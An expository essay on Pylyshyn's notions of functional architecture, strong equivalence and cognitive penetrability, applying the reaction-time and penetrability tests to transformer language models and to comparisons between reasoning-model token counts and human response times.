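# Functional architecture and cognitive penetrability: how to tell where the cognitive level begins, in minds and in trained networks

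## Levels of explanation and the idea of a functional architecture

Cognitive science explains people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and memories, and by the mental processes that work on them. Such a process runs in steps, and explaining it requires identifying which steps a mind can take without further thinking. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, used the term *functional architecture* for the fixed basic operations and resources that make up a system's cognitive processes. In later texts he usually wrote "cognitive architecture". He took the idea from computers, which can run endlessly many programs, but each program combines the same small set of operations built into the machine.

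Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, separated these fixed capacities from the representations and algorithms that a person uses on a given occasion. To tell them apart, he proposed that a capacity belongs to the architecture only if goals, beliefs and inferences cannot influence it, a condition he called cognitive impenetrability. His book *Computation and Cognition* followed in 1984. The boundary is hard to find in people and harder to find in a neural network such as a language model, where nobody chose the operations one by one, and where behaviour changes both when developers train the system further and when a user tells it something.

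### Why there has to be a lowest level

Suppose a psychologist draws a diagram to explain how people solve puzzles, and one box is labelled "solve the puzzle". The diagram may predict people's answers well without explaining how people reach them. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a general form of this objection. If intelligent behaviour comes from inner mental processes, those processes need explaining too, and if they are explained by more mental processes, the explanation never ends. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner had a similar complaint and concluded that psychology should do without mental terms.

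*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) describes the solution that cognitive psychologists adopted, following the philosopher Robert Cummins. They name the function they want to explain, break it into simpler functions that together perform it, and break those down in turn. They stop when a function is simple enough for a causal law to explain it as the working of a physical device. Such a function is a primitive operation, which contains no further cognitive steps.

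Dawson's example is colour vision. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz, building on Thomas Young, proposed that the eye has three kinds of nerve fibre, each most sensitive to a different colour, and that every colour we see results from some mixture of their activity. He admitted that he had no anatomical basis for this. The theory was accepted because it predicted the results of colour-mixing experiments and made sense of colour blindness. Physiologists did not find the physical components that do what Helmholtz's fibres were supposed to do until the twentieth century. The three detectors were reasonable candidates for primitives long before this discovery, but the explanation was incomplete without it.

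Pylyshyn considers how simple a primitive has to be in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the 1984 book. He starts from two mistakes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had warned against in their studies of human problem-solving. Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud and looked for a set of operators, or elementary moves, that would account for each step from one state of the problem to the next. If the operators are too coarse, the real problem-solving is hidden inside one of them. If they are too fine, the person's choice of the next step seems arbitrary, because the description leaves out the larger plan that explains it.

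The philosopher Daniel Dennett had allowed a theory to put little agents, "homunculi", inside the mind as long as each one did its work through a committee of stupider ones. Pylyshyn is stricter, and considers an account superficial wherever a supposedly basic operation still involves problem-solving, even if the problem is much easier than the original.

Subtraction, which a model of school arithmetic might well treat as a basic step, appears to consist of many smaller ones. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, and later Brown and Kurt VanLehn, studied the mistakes children make in subtraction problems. These mistakes look like random carelessness, but to account for them systematically, the researchers had to postulate a large number of detailed sub-processes and rules.

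Pylyshyn concedes that the ban on hidden problem-solving is not much of a test by itself, since applying it requires already knowing where problem-solving occurs. Running a model on a computer is not enough either. It proves that no little agent is still doing the work unexplained, but engineers chose the computer's basic operations for reasons of technology and price, and nobody has reason to think that the mind's are the same. Pylyshyn does not claim to have necessary and sufficient conditions for an operation to be primitive. He treats primitiveness as relative to a theory and supported by evidence that accumulates.

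### Three levels and a calculator

Where the analysis should stop depends on what kind of explanation a pattern of behaviour needs. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* distinguishes three kinds. Explanations at the *physical level* appeal to physical or biological law, for example to explain why alcohol slows people's reactions or why memory gets worse with age. Explanations at the *semantic level* appeal to what a system's states represent. People come to a lecture because they believe that someone will speak in that room at that hour. If they hear that the speaker has not arrived, or that there is a bomb scare, they stay away. No physical description of the stimulus would yield this prediction, because any of an unlimited number of sentences, spoken or printed, would have the same effect if it led people to the same belief.

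Explanation by content raises an old puzzle about how something that may not exist can help cause behaviour. King Arthur's knights did what they did because they were looking for the Holy Grail, and this explains their behaviour even if there was no Grail. To solve the puzzle, most cognitive scientists adopted a *symbol level* between the other two, where the system holds its beliefs and goals as codes, and the physical form of those codes causes its behaviour. For example, someone who knows that John is married to Mary or to Susan, and then learns that it is not Susan, concludes that it is Mary. The inference is equally valid with the letters P and Q in place of the marriages, so a device that responds only to the shapes of "or" and "not" can perform it without understanding marriage. Computers show that a system can obey physical law throughout and still behave in ways that make sense in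 terms of what its codes represent.

Pylyshyn illustrates the levels with nine questions about an electromechanical calculator. The question of why its printing is faint and irregular has a physical-level answer, which refers to electrical or mechanical parts. Other questions need a symbol-level answer, which describes the calculator's method. For example, the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than that of a small one, but sums take the same time whatever their size. Presumably its procedure for logarithms needs more steps for larger numbers, while its procedure for addition does not. It is especially fast with the logarithm of 1, perhaps because that answer was already stored. These symbol-level explanations would hold for any machine that ran the same procedure on the same codes.

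How does the calculator "know" what the square root is when someone presses the root key? Pylyshyn first assigns this question to the symbol level, since part of the answer is the algorithm. But part of the answer lies at the semantic level, because calling the output a square root, and not just a string of digits, relates the digits to numbers and the procedure to a mathematical function. Computer scientists do this when they prove that a program is correct, which requires them to describe the machine by what its states represent.

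Not every question clearly belongs to one level. One example is why large numbers take longer than small ones. Pylyshyn assigns this question to the symbol level in his main text, but in a footnote he groups it with observations that may reveal more about the physical level. Either could be right for a particular machine, since the delay could come from a longer procedure or from wheels that have further to turn.

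Two more of the questions are about rounding. One is why some digits disappear when an answer is too long for the window, and the other is why the last digit is sometimes off by one even when the answer fits. Answering them requires knowing the size of the machine's registers (the slots that hold numbers during a calculation) and what happens when a number is too big for its slot. Pylyshyn calls register size a fact about the machine's architecture and places it between the symbol level and the physical level. It is not a physical property, because calculators with nothing physical in common can have registers of the same size, and it may not be a feature of the program either.

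### The architecture as a programmer meets it

A computer's functional architecture is whatever a programmer can take for granted: the basic operations, the way the machine encodes, stores and retrieves symbols, and limits such as the size of a register. Pylyshyn compared specifying an architecture to writing the manual for a programming language. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, similarly define the architecture as the fixed structure that provides the framework for cognitive processing.

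Applied to people, the idea separates two sources of behaviour, which are what we know, whether we were told it, read it or worked it out, and the capacities that come with the kind of mind we have. Pylyshyn thought much of this capacity was innate and some might come from maturation or practice. Explanations at the *cognitive level* use representations and the processes that operate on them, so this level includes both the semantic and the symbol level. The architecture is what such explanations take as given. Explaining why people have this architecture and not another requires biology, or some other account that does not appeal to their reasons.

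A functional architecture can be fixed without being built into the hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes Alan Turing's proof that there is a universal machine which can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine of the type he had defined, given a coded description of it. Ordinary computers can do the same until their memory runs out. A program can therefore supply a set of operations on which other programs run, called a *virtual machine*. Examples include the programming language Lisp and Soar, a system that Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom developed as a theory of the mind's architecture. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2000) writes in *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture* that when machine X emulates machine Y, the code you write has to be code for Y.

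Pylyshyn agreed with Newell that virtual architectures are as real as any other. The only difference he acknowledged was that some machines revert to a different architecture when turned off, which he thought theoretically irrelevant. Egerland (2000) quotes this remark in the same online discussion.

This leaves a stack of machines, one running on another, and we have to decide which one is the cognitive architecture. *Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture* (Worrall, 2000) reports Pylyshyn's answer. For any given computational process, exactly one level counts as the cognitive architecture, and it is the level at which the data structures stand for the objects of thought, such as percepts, memories, goals and beliefs. Everything beneath is implementation, however much organisation it has. The claim that there is only one such level is strong, and it does not follow from the notion of a virtual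 machine, since a system could in principle have meaningful states at two levels, with the higher ones composed of the lower.

The choice matters because an algorithm requires certain operations to be available. Hash coding, a common way of looking things up in a table, requires an operation that retrieves a symbol from its address in one step. Turing's original machine stores its symbols in a line along a tape and has no such operation, so it cannot execute the method directly. Similarly, the strategy behind the game of Twenty Questions halves the remaining candidates with every question. A machine that can only retrieve items by name cannot use this strategy unless it can also determine the order of the names, as it can if the names are numerals and it can do arithmetic.

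Pylyshyn's general condition in *Constraining Functional Architecture* is that a machine executes an algorithm directly if, for every elementary step, it has an operation with matching inputs and outputs. If it must build a step from several of its own operations, it is emulating a different machine, and the emulated machine is the one that executes the algorithm. Pylyshyn stresses that, as a result, nobody can describe a mental process in neutral terms, because writing down the steps already assumes a machine that can perform them.

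### The Morse-code box

The examples so far have been machines whose workings someone could look up. Pylyshyn invented another to show how little we may learn about a machine from a regularity in its behaviour when nobody can look up how it works.

Suppose you find a sealed box with wires coming out of it. You attach a recorder and see pulses, including single spikes and pairs of spikes. When a single and a pair occur next to each other, the pair nearly always comes first. The single comes first only right after the sequence long blip, short blip, long blip, short blip. You watch for a long time and the pattern holds. You could very easily write a computer model that reproduces it. What would you learn from the model about how the box works?

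According to Pylyshyn, we can learn nothing, or almost nothing, about the box's wiring from the pattern. The box transmits English words in Morse code, where one short pulse is *e*, two short pulses are *i*, and long-short-long-short is *c*. The pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". (English has exceptions such as "weird", but Pylyshyn stipulates a reliable pattern, and the exceptions would also be facts about spelling rather than wiring.) If the same box transmits German or French words, the regularity disappears, even though the wiring hasn't changed.

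We can't infer what the box can do from what it does in its usual surroundings. It could send *e* and *i* in either order after any letter, so a good theory of the box has to cover messages it could send but never has. The recordings do show a little about how the box is built, such as that it can produce pulses of two lengths. But the striking regularity in the order of *e* and *i*, which a scientist would be most tempted to build into a model of the mechanism, comes entirely from what the pulses represent.

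### Same answers, same method

A model of the box that reproduced the recorded pulses would be *weakly equivalent* to it, as far as the recordings went. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same primitive operations. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator will both add 348 and 275 to get 623. The child adds column by column and carries the one, while the calculator probably uses binary codes and special-purpose circuits, so the two are only weakly equivalent. Someone who wants to know how children add will learn very little from the calculator.

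Pylyshyn required a theory of mind to be strongly equivalent to the mind, which means it must specify the same algorithm the mind uses. This requirement depends on the functional architecture, because "the same algorithm" has no definite meaning until we settle what counts as one step. Many psychologists thought the requirement was impossible to meet. They reasoned that if behaviour is the only evidence, two models with identical behaviour must be equally good. John Anderson defended a version of this argument in 1978, claiming that we cannot in principle tell from behaviour alone which of two behaviourally equivalent models is right.

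Pylyshyn had two replies. The first is that psychology is no worse off here than physics. Sufficiently contrived laws could make a flat Earth fit every observation, but no one thinks the Earth's shape is indeterminate. Scientists look for the most general laws, and a theory that needs adjusting after each new observation does not state them. The second reply is that behaviour comes in different kinds. A linguist records the sentences people utter, which a grammar has to generate, but also asks speakers whether a sentence is ambiguous and uses their replies as evidence about its structure. Similarly, a psychologist can treat a person's answer as the output of a mental process and the time it took as evidence about that process. A program that calculated the answer and then printed a predicted reaction time beside it might fit all the data, but nobody would accept it as a model of how the person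 reached the answer.

This answers the claim that choosing between such models is impossible in principle. Timing and people's own reports may still not be enough in practice, and *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that they cannot be. According to that paper, no such evidence bears on the choice between rival computational models unless the types of state in a model correspond to types of brain state, so researchers have to study mental procedures and the brain together. The objection applies differently to artificial networks, because researchers with access to a network can record every number inside it, although they still need to do much more to learn what, if anything, those numbers represent.

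### Neural networks and transformers

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. The weights determine what the network computes, and a process called *training* sets them. A program runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers may later train the network further on new examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the network. When networks of this general kind became popular in psychology in the 1980s, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the networks lacked a symbol level.

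Most current language models are *transformers*, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens it has to work with at a given moment are its *context*, which can include instructions, a question, a document and whatever it has written so far. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, in amounts that depend on what the lists contain. A small network of ordinary units then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A program picks one and adds it to the context, and the model runs again. Each new token therefore takes one pass through the same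 layers with the same weights, and anything a user tells the model changes only the context.

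## Testing a proposed basic operation by the time and memory it uses

A model of a mental process depends on its grain, which is how much work the modeller counts as one step. Newell and Simon's warnings about steps that are too coarse or too fine do not settle whether a particular step is the right size. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn describes tests that can show that a supposedly primitive operation contains smaller steps. The tests cannot show that an operation is primitive, because a better experiment may later reveal smaller steps that they missed.

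### Finding steps inside a step

A primitive operation has no intermediate representational states. Pylyshyn derives this rule from strong equivalence, which requires a model to use the same method as the person it models. Such a model has to include every representational state the person goes through, because each one helps explain what the person does.

Suppose someone works out 17 times 6 by finding ten sixes (60) and seven sixes (42), then adding them. For this person, multiplication is not a primitive operation. A model that multiplies in a single step leaves out the two partial products, so it can't explain why the person would answer 92 if they misremembered seven sixes as 32.

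One of the earliest ways to find such states is to ask people to think aloud. Newell and Simon used recordings of people doing this to look for the smallest set of operators that would account for the largest number of moves between states. Other researchers added video of people's hands and records of their eye movements. Thinking aloud only works for slow, deliberate tasks, and even then people may leave out steps they took or rationalise afterwards by describing steps they never took. Finding a real intermediate step is enough to show that an operation is not primitive, but we can't conclude that an operation is primitive just because nobody reports one.

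Mistakes can reveal steps that nobody reports. The research on children's subtraction relied only on wrong answers, without protocols or reaction times. A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger one in each column will say that 52 minus 37 is 25. If the child makes the same mistake on every problem that requires borrowing, the child is probably using a procedure that handles each column separately and has no step for borrowing.

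Another sign that an operation is not primitive is that another process can use its intermediate results. Pylyshyn cites evidence that parts of the grammatical analysis of a sentence become available while people are still processing it. If so, understanding a sentence is not a primitive operation, even if it feels effortless.

### Complexity equivalence

Pylyshyn's next test is whether two processes are *complexity equivalent*, meaning that their use of time or memory varies in the same way with properties of the input. The total time or memory doesn't matter, since a faster machine would run either process in less time.

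Direct lookup finds a record in a store by going straight to its address. Binary search, the strategy behind Twenty Questions, works on a sorted list and rules out half of the remaining items with each check. Linear search checks the items one after another until it finds the right one, which takes an average of (n + 1)/2 checks for a list of n items.

| Items stored | Direct lookup | Binary search | Linear search (average) |
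|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 step | about 3 steps | 4.5 steps |
| 64 | 1 step | about 6 steps | 32.5 steps |
| 1,024 | 1 step | about 10 steps | 512.5 steps |

All three methods return the same record, so they are weakly equivalent. When the store doubles in size, direct lookup takes the same time, binary search takes one more step, and linear search takes about twice as long. These patterns would be the same on a machine a thousand times faster.

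The test also shows which steps a modeller may merge. Direct lookup might consist of three steps: calculate the address, go there and copy what it contains. If each step takes a fixed amount of time and memory, the modeller can treat the three as one operation, because their total is also fixed. Linear search contains a loop, and the number of repetitions depends on the length of the list. A model with a single fixed-time operation called "find the item" would predict that search time stays the same as the list gets longer, when it actually rises. "Find the item" therefore can't be a primitive operation in a system that searches this way, and neither can any process that calls itself a varying number of times.

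A method keeps the same pattern of time and memory use only on a suitable architecture. Pylyshyn points out that if Turing's original machine emulated direct lookup on its tape, the number of steps would grow with the square of the number of stored strings. This makes the test useful for psychology, because a researcher can compare how time and memory use vary without already knowing the architecture, then use the comparison to work out what it is.

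Computer scientists usually ask how time or memory use grows with the number of items in the worst case. Pylyshyn wanted a finer comparison that considers any property of the input. For example, ordinary merge sort does about the same amount of work on a jumbled list as on an ordered one, while a variant that looks for ordered stretches can finish an ordered list in one pass. In the worst case the work grows at the same rate for both, but they are not complexity equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense. Two linear searches that go through the same list in opposite directions are not equivalent either. In a list of eight, one reaches the third item in three steps and the other in six. Many theorists would call these the same algorithm, so Pylyshyn's criterion is stricter than common usage here.

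In another way the test is too lenient, and Pylyshyn calls it necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. The person who multiplies 17 by 6 in parts may go through the same three steps for every problem of that size. The time and memory used would then be constant, so a modeller could treat the three steps as one basic operation and still pass the test, even though the person has two partial products in mind along the way. Only evidence of those intermediate states would rule out the merged model.

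### What reaction times can show

Psychologists cannot count the steps in a mental process directly, so they time people doing tasks. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes how the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders began this work in the nineteenth century. In one task, people pressed a key when they felt a mild shock to the foot. In another, the shock could come to either foot, and they pressed the key for that foot. Donders subtracted the first time from the second and took the difference as the time needed to decide. This method assumes that adding a decision leaves every other stage unchanged, an assumption critics questioned at the time.

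The psychologist Saul Sternberg got around the problem by keeping the stages the same and changing the amount of work inside one of them. In his 1966 memory-scanning experiment, people held a short list of items in mind, then saw a probe item and answered as quickly and accurately as possible whether it was on the list. Sternberg varied the length of the list.

If people compare the probe with the remembered items one at a time and stop when they find a match, a "no" takes as many comparisons as there are items, and a "yes" takes about half as many on average. With lists of two, four and six items, "no" would take 2, 4 and 6 comparisons, and "yes" would take an average of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. On a graph of time against list length, the line for "yes" should therefore be half as steep as the line for "no". If people go through the whole list even after finding a match, the two lines should have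 the same slope.

Sternberg's results fitted the second prediction, since each extra item added about the same time to both answers. He proposed a model in which it is more efficient to search the whole list, even after finding the item. This could be true, for example, if comparing items is quick but checking whether there was a match is slow, because a full search needs only one check at the end.

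The two hypotheses predict the same answers and differ only in timing, so the experiment illustrates Pylyshyn's reply to Anderson that timing can help to decide between such models. Sternberg's data count against the simplest search that stops at a match, but response times that rise with list length do not by themselves prove that people compare the probe with the items one by one. A mind that compared the probe with all the items at once could also take longer over longer lists, if the comparisons shared a limited capacity and each one slowed down as the list grew.

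Experiments on visual search have the same strength and the same limit. People find a red object among green ones equally fast however many green ones there are. A red circle among red squares and green circles takes them longer to find as the number of objects grows. To explain this, the psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that separate detectors pick out basic features such as colour, and that attention then moves from place to place when a target is a combination of features. Finding a combination would then involve a loop, so it could not be primitive. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues later kept the distinction between early detection and attention, but proposed that the early detectors also guide attention towards likely places.

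All these inferences also assume that time increases with the number of primitive steps. Pylyshyn insists that this assumption is needed because he thinks a type of mental event has no duration of its own. Each time someone thinks that 2 plus 3 is 5, some event in the brain has a duration, just as it has a temperature, but nothing guarantees that either is the same every time. An elementary operation may turn out to always take about the same time, but this would be a discovery about brains rather than part of what it means to perform the operation.

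The assumption can fail even in a computer, where a program may take longer on one run because the disk drive's arm has further to move. The delay has nothing to do with the algorithm, and another machine running the same program would not show it. People may also produce delays deliberately, for instance if they take a task as a request to imagine an event at its natural speed. Pylyshyn proposes trusting reaction times where other methods point to the same conclusion.

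### Could people be imitating another machine?

A person with a pencil and enough time can follow the steps of any computer program. Pylyshyn accepts that people can therefore emulate any architecture we can conceive of, and could perhaps imitate its timing by spending a constant time on each of its primitive operations. An experimenter measuring their reaction times would then learn about the emulated machine, not the architecture people are born with.

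Pylyshyn replies that every method rests on assumptions, which gain support if the method keeps revealing general facts. One assumption is that when an operation takes only 20 to 100 milliseconds, the experimenter is measuring the primitive level. This is reasonable, since a person emulating another machine needs several steps of their own for each of the machine's steps, and so short an interval hardly leaves time for them. But Pylyshyn allows that some slow operations may also be primitive, and people need more than a second to form a mental image. Long practice may also turn a slow sequence into a fast primitive operation.

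He treats a long reaction time as a warning that a task may involve more than a basic operation. Psychologists have often studied how people look up words in memory by asking them whether a string of letters is a word. People answer faster if they have just seen a word with a related meaning. But answering takes considerably longer than the few hundred milliseconds it takes to read a word. Some researchers therefore came to suspect that people were making a more complex decision, such as double-checking, and that the related word affected this decision and not the lookup.

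### Fixed depth in a language model

Researchers know in advance how much computation each step of a language model takes. In each pass, a transformer uses the same number of layers whether the question is "2 + 2" or a hard problem in logic. At each layer, a position can only take in information that earlier layers have computed, so in one pass through a 40-layer model, no chain of dependent steps from layer to layer can be longer than 40.

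A pass through a network of fixed depth can still take varying amounts of time, because attention draws on all the earlier tokens and so involves more calculation when the context is longer. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports response times almost proportional to the number of tokens, with a further slowdown as the context grew. But the extra calculation runs in parallel within each layer, so the chain of dependent steps stays the same length.

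The complexity test is weaker for trained networks than for people. If a person's reaction time stays constant as a task gets bigger, that is evidence that the task involves no loop, because the time could have risen. The number of layers in a network's forward pass is fixed by design, whatever the network is doing, so constant depth is no evidence that any particular operation is primitive.

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can do in one pass. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve, where some gates detect whether enough of their inputs are on. The circuits can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than a polynomial, and their number of layers stays fixed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network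 are connected, such as whether a series of direct flights leads from one city to another. If widely held but unproven conjectures in complexity theory are true, no fixed number of layers is enough to do this for networks of every size. Widening the layers probably doesn't help, because according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input.

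A model can go further if it writes down intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Through the written tokens, a result from the last layer of one pass becomes available to the first layer of the next. The gain depends on how many steps it writes:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows.
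- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can recognise every regular language, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). These are the patterns that a device with a fixed number of internal states can detect.
- If it grows as a polynomial, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal too.
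- With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, it does so by using the written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and the contents of its tape.

The limits apply to any transformer that meets the assumptions, regardless of its training. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this does not mean training will find them.

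Experiments on small models agree with the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained transformers to work out the combined effect of a series of moves, much like tracking cups as someone shuffles them. With a chain of thought, the models answered correctly at every length, but erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance. Models that never had a chain handled short series, but their accuracy dropped to the predicted limit when the series was too long for their depth.

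Even so, a model may need fewer steps than there are moves. It could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that a series of 1,024 moves would take about 10 rounds. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists methods of this kind among the strategies that transformers learn, and notes that shortcuts are common in practice. Two models with the same fixed depth and the same answers may therefore use different algorithms, and we cannot infer from the depth which algorithm a model uses.

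### Reasoning length and human response times

A language model has a fixed depth, so it can do more serial work on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the length of this chain is the models' closest equivalent to a reaction time.

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people and counted the models' tokens. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

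Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compare DeepSeek-R1's token counts with human response times. Within a type of problem, the average correlation was 0.57, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across types, the correlation was 0.97, but it compares only seven averages, and a few large differences between types can produce much of it.

Vankov and colleagues soon objected, pointing out that reasoning models write at length even about "2 + 2". They suggested that the models have learned to be verbose rather than to adjust their effort to the problem. Dujmović objected that two systems can have similar performance profiles without sharing a mechanism, and compared the inference to one from a bird to a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending a similarity at the level of rational behaviour, not of algorithms. This is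 sensible, but it means giving up any claim to strong equivalence.

Hu and Wang tested the objection that the models are just verbose, using two open-weight models from OpenAI with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without a carry, at three settings of reasoning effort. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problems were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference. This is hard to explain if the models simply pad every answer.

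The study provides less evidence about effort, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. The carrying results don't identify an algorithm either. The column-by-column method that children learn has an extra step for a carry, but other methods might too.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Longer questions take people longer to read, so a correlation may partly reflect reading time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controls for question length and still finds a clear relationship for the larger OpenAI model. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words and found that one model wrote more for the items that took people longer, but the overall results showed no general match.

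There is also evidence that people and models stop for different reasons. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same problem and found that models wrote more when they were wrong, while people spent less time. The length of a chain therefore depends on when a model stops as well as on how much work the problem needs, and training affects this. Hu and Wang describe models trained to copy the chains of a stronger reasoning model. These models still wrote long chains, but the average correlation between chain length and human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had learned from.

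Donders' subtraction method has a similar problem when applied to token counts. If a model solves two problems one after the other, it should use about as many tokens as it does when solving them separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes how Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards this additivity. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the deviation from additivity fell by 40.5 percent. Since it took extra training to bring the totals closer, a researcher can't assume that subtracting one token count from another gives the number of tokens a stage uses.

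A chain of thought also looks like a thinking-aloud protocol, and de Varda and colleagues accept that it may be no more transparent than one. An important difference is that the model's later passes take the tokens it has written as input. By Pylyshyn's rule, if those tokens hold partial results that later passes use, the whole solution is not a primitive operation. But some written steps may not be part of the computation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports research in which models performed almost as well after researchers cut half of the reasoning. This is compatible with the experiments in which erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance, because a model may need a chain without needing every part of it.

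Unlike a reaction time, a token count gives the exact number of passes. A researcher still needs another assumption to infer an algorithm's steps from the passes, since one pass may carry out several steps or none. Pylyshyn's worry about emulation also applies. If a model writes out the moves of a Turing machine, its token counts will follow the number of moves, and a researcher will learn very little from them about the operations the model itself uses to produce each token.

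## The penetrability test, and which effects of belief count

A functional architecture is supposed to separate people's knowledge from the fixed capacities they use to apply it. The timing test compares how much work a process does on different inputs, but it cannot show whether the process draws on what a person knows. Pylyshyn therefore proposes a second test, which is to change what people believe or want and check whether a supposedly basic operation changes too. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* he says this test is in many ways the more fundamental of the two.

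A function is *cognitively penetrable* if it changes with a person's beliefs or goals in a way that is rational given the content of those beliefs or goals. "Function" here means a mathematical function, a rule that gives an output for each input, such as a response time for each distance. If no change of belief or goal affects the function in this way, it is impenetrable.

The abstract of the 1980 article leaves out the condition that the change be rational. In it, Pylyshyn rules out any influence of beliefs, goals or tacit knowledge (what people know and use without being able to state it) on functional architecture. By that wording, the heartbeat is penetrable, since bad news can speed it up. Under the test in the 1984 book, the change must also make sense given what the news says, and most of the disputes about the test concern this condition.

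### One function under two beliefs

Pylyshyn's example is an imagined object that people believe to be very heavy and therefore unable to accelerate quickly when pushed. In a hypothetical test, people imagine pushing a box across a floor and press a key when it arrives. They take half a second per imagined metre, so the time for a distance d is f1(d) = 0.5d. After being told that the box is full of lead, they take 1.5 seconds per metre, so the function becomes f2(d) = 1.5d.

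People expect a box of lead to move slowly, and in the second set their times changed to match. Any explanation of the times therefore has to include what people believe about the box and how they infer that a heavy box will move slowly. The first set alone might suggest that the mind has a basic operation for moving an image at a fixed speed, but the second set counts against this.

You can check that the content of the news makes the difference by giving it in another form. People can read it, hear it in another language or work it out from a label on the box. These events have very little in common physically, but the slowing should be the same. You can also add a belief that removes the reason for the slowing. If people learn that the box stands on a motorised trolley that keeps the same speed under any load, they still believe that the box is heavy but no longer have a reason to imagine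 it moving slowly. If their times go back to half a second per metre, the belief about weight was affecting their times through inference.

Replying to Worrall in their online discussion of Pylyshyn, Harnad gives one real example of each kind. The moon illusion is impenetrable, since the moon looks bigger near the horizon than high in the sky even to people who know that its size and distance are the same. His penetrable example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. You pick a door, the host (who knows where the prize is) opens another door with nothing behind it, and you may then switch to the remaining one. Most people think that switching makes no difference, but it wins whenever your first choice was wrong, which is two times in three. People who come to understand this change their answer, though Harnad remarks that it can take them quite a while.

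### Why a basic operation has to be impenetrable

Pylyshyn wanted such a test for a practical reason. If modellers may choose any basic operations and adjust them after each experiment, they can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. His argument for using penetrability to restrict the choice has three premises.

1. When people learn something and then behave differently in a way that makes sense given what they learned, a cognitive theory explains the change by new representations, on which the same basic operations continue to work.
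2. If one of those operations also changed in a way that made sense given what people learned, this change would need the same kind of explanation, by representations and the processes that work on them.
3. An operation that needs such an explanation is not primitive, because a primitive operation has no further cognitive steps inside it.

It follows that primitive operations must be impenetrable. We explain a person's actions by what they believe and want, and the argument applies the same standard to the parts of a mind. If a part behaves as a person does, its behaviour needs the same sort of explanation. The stupidest of Dennett's homunculi, those at the bottom of the hierarchy, must therefore have no beliefs or goals.

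The third premise follows from what "primitive" means in this theory, so the argument depends on the other two.

Computer programs that rewrite their own instructions are consistent with the first premise, because an ordinary computer always has a level that stays fixed. The instructions change, and may change for good reasons, but whatever rewrites them and runs the new ones works the same way before and after.

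But that level may be of little use to a psychologist. In a person, the only operations that never change with belief might be those of single nerve cells, far below anything that represents a belief or a goal. Pylyshyn needs the stronger claim that a fixed set of operations exists at the level where codes represent what people think about. The idea of a computer does not guarantee this. He presents it as an assumption, namely that cognitive phenomena form a "natural kind" which representations and programs running on a fixed architecture can fully explain.

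The second premise relies on the *autonomy of the semantic level*, which means that explanations by content capture patterns that physical explanations would miss. For example, people stay away from a lecture because of a bomb scare, however the news reaches them. Pylyshyn tries physical explanations first, then explanations by operations on codes, and turns to beliefs and goals only for what these leave unexplained. This order keeps him from attributing beliefs to streams, rocks and thermostats.

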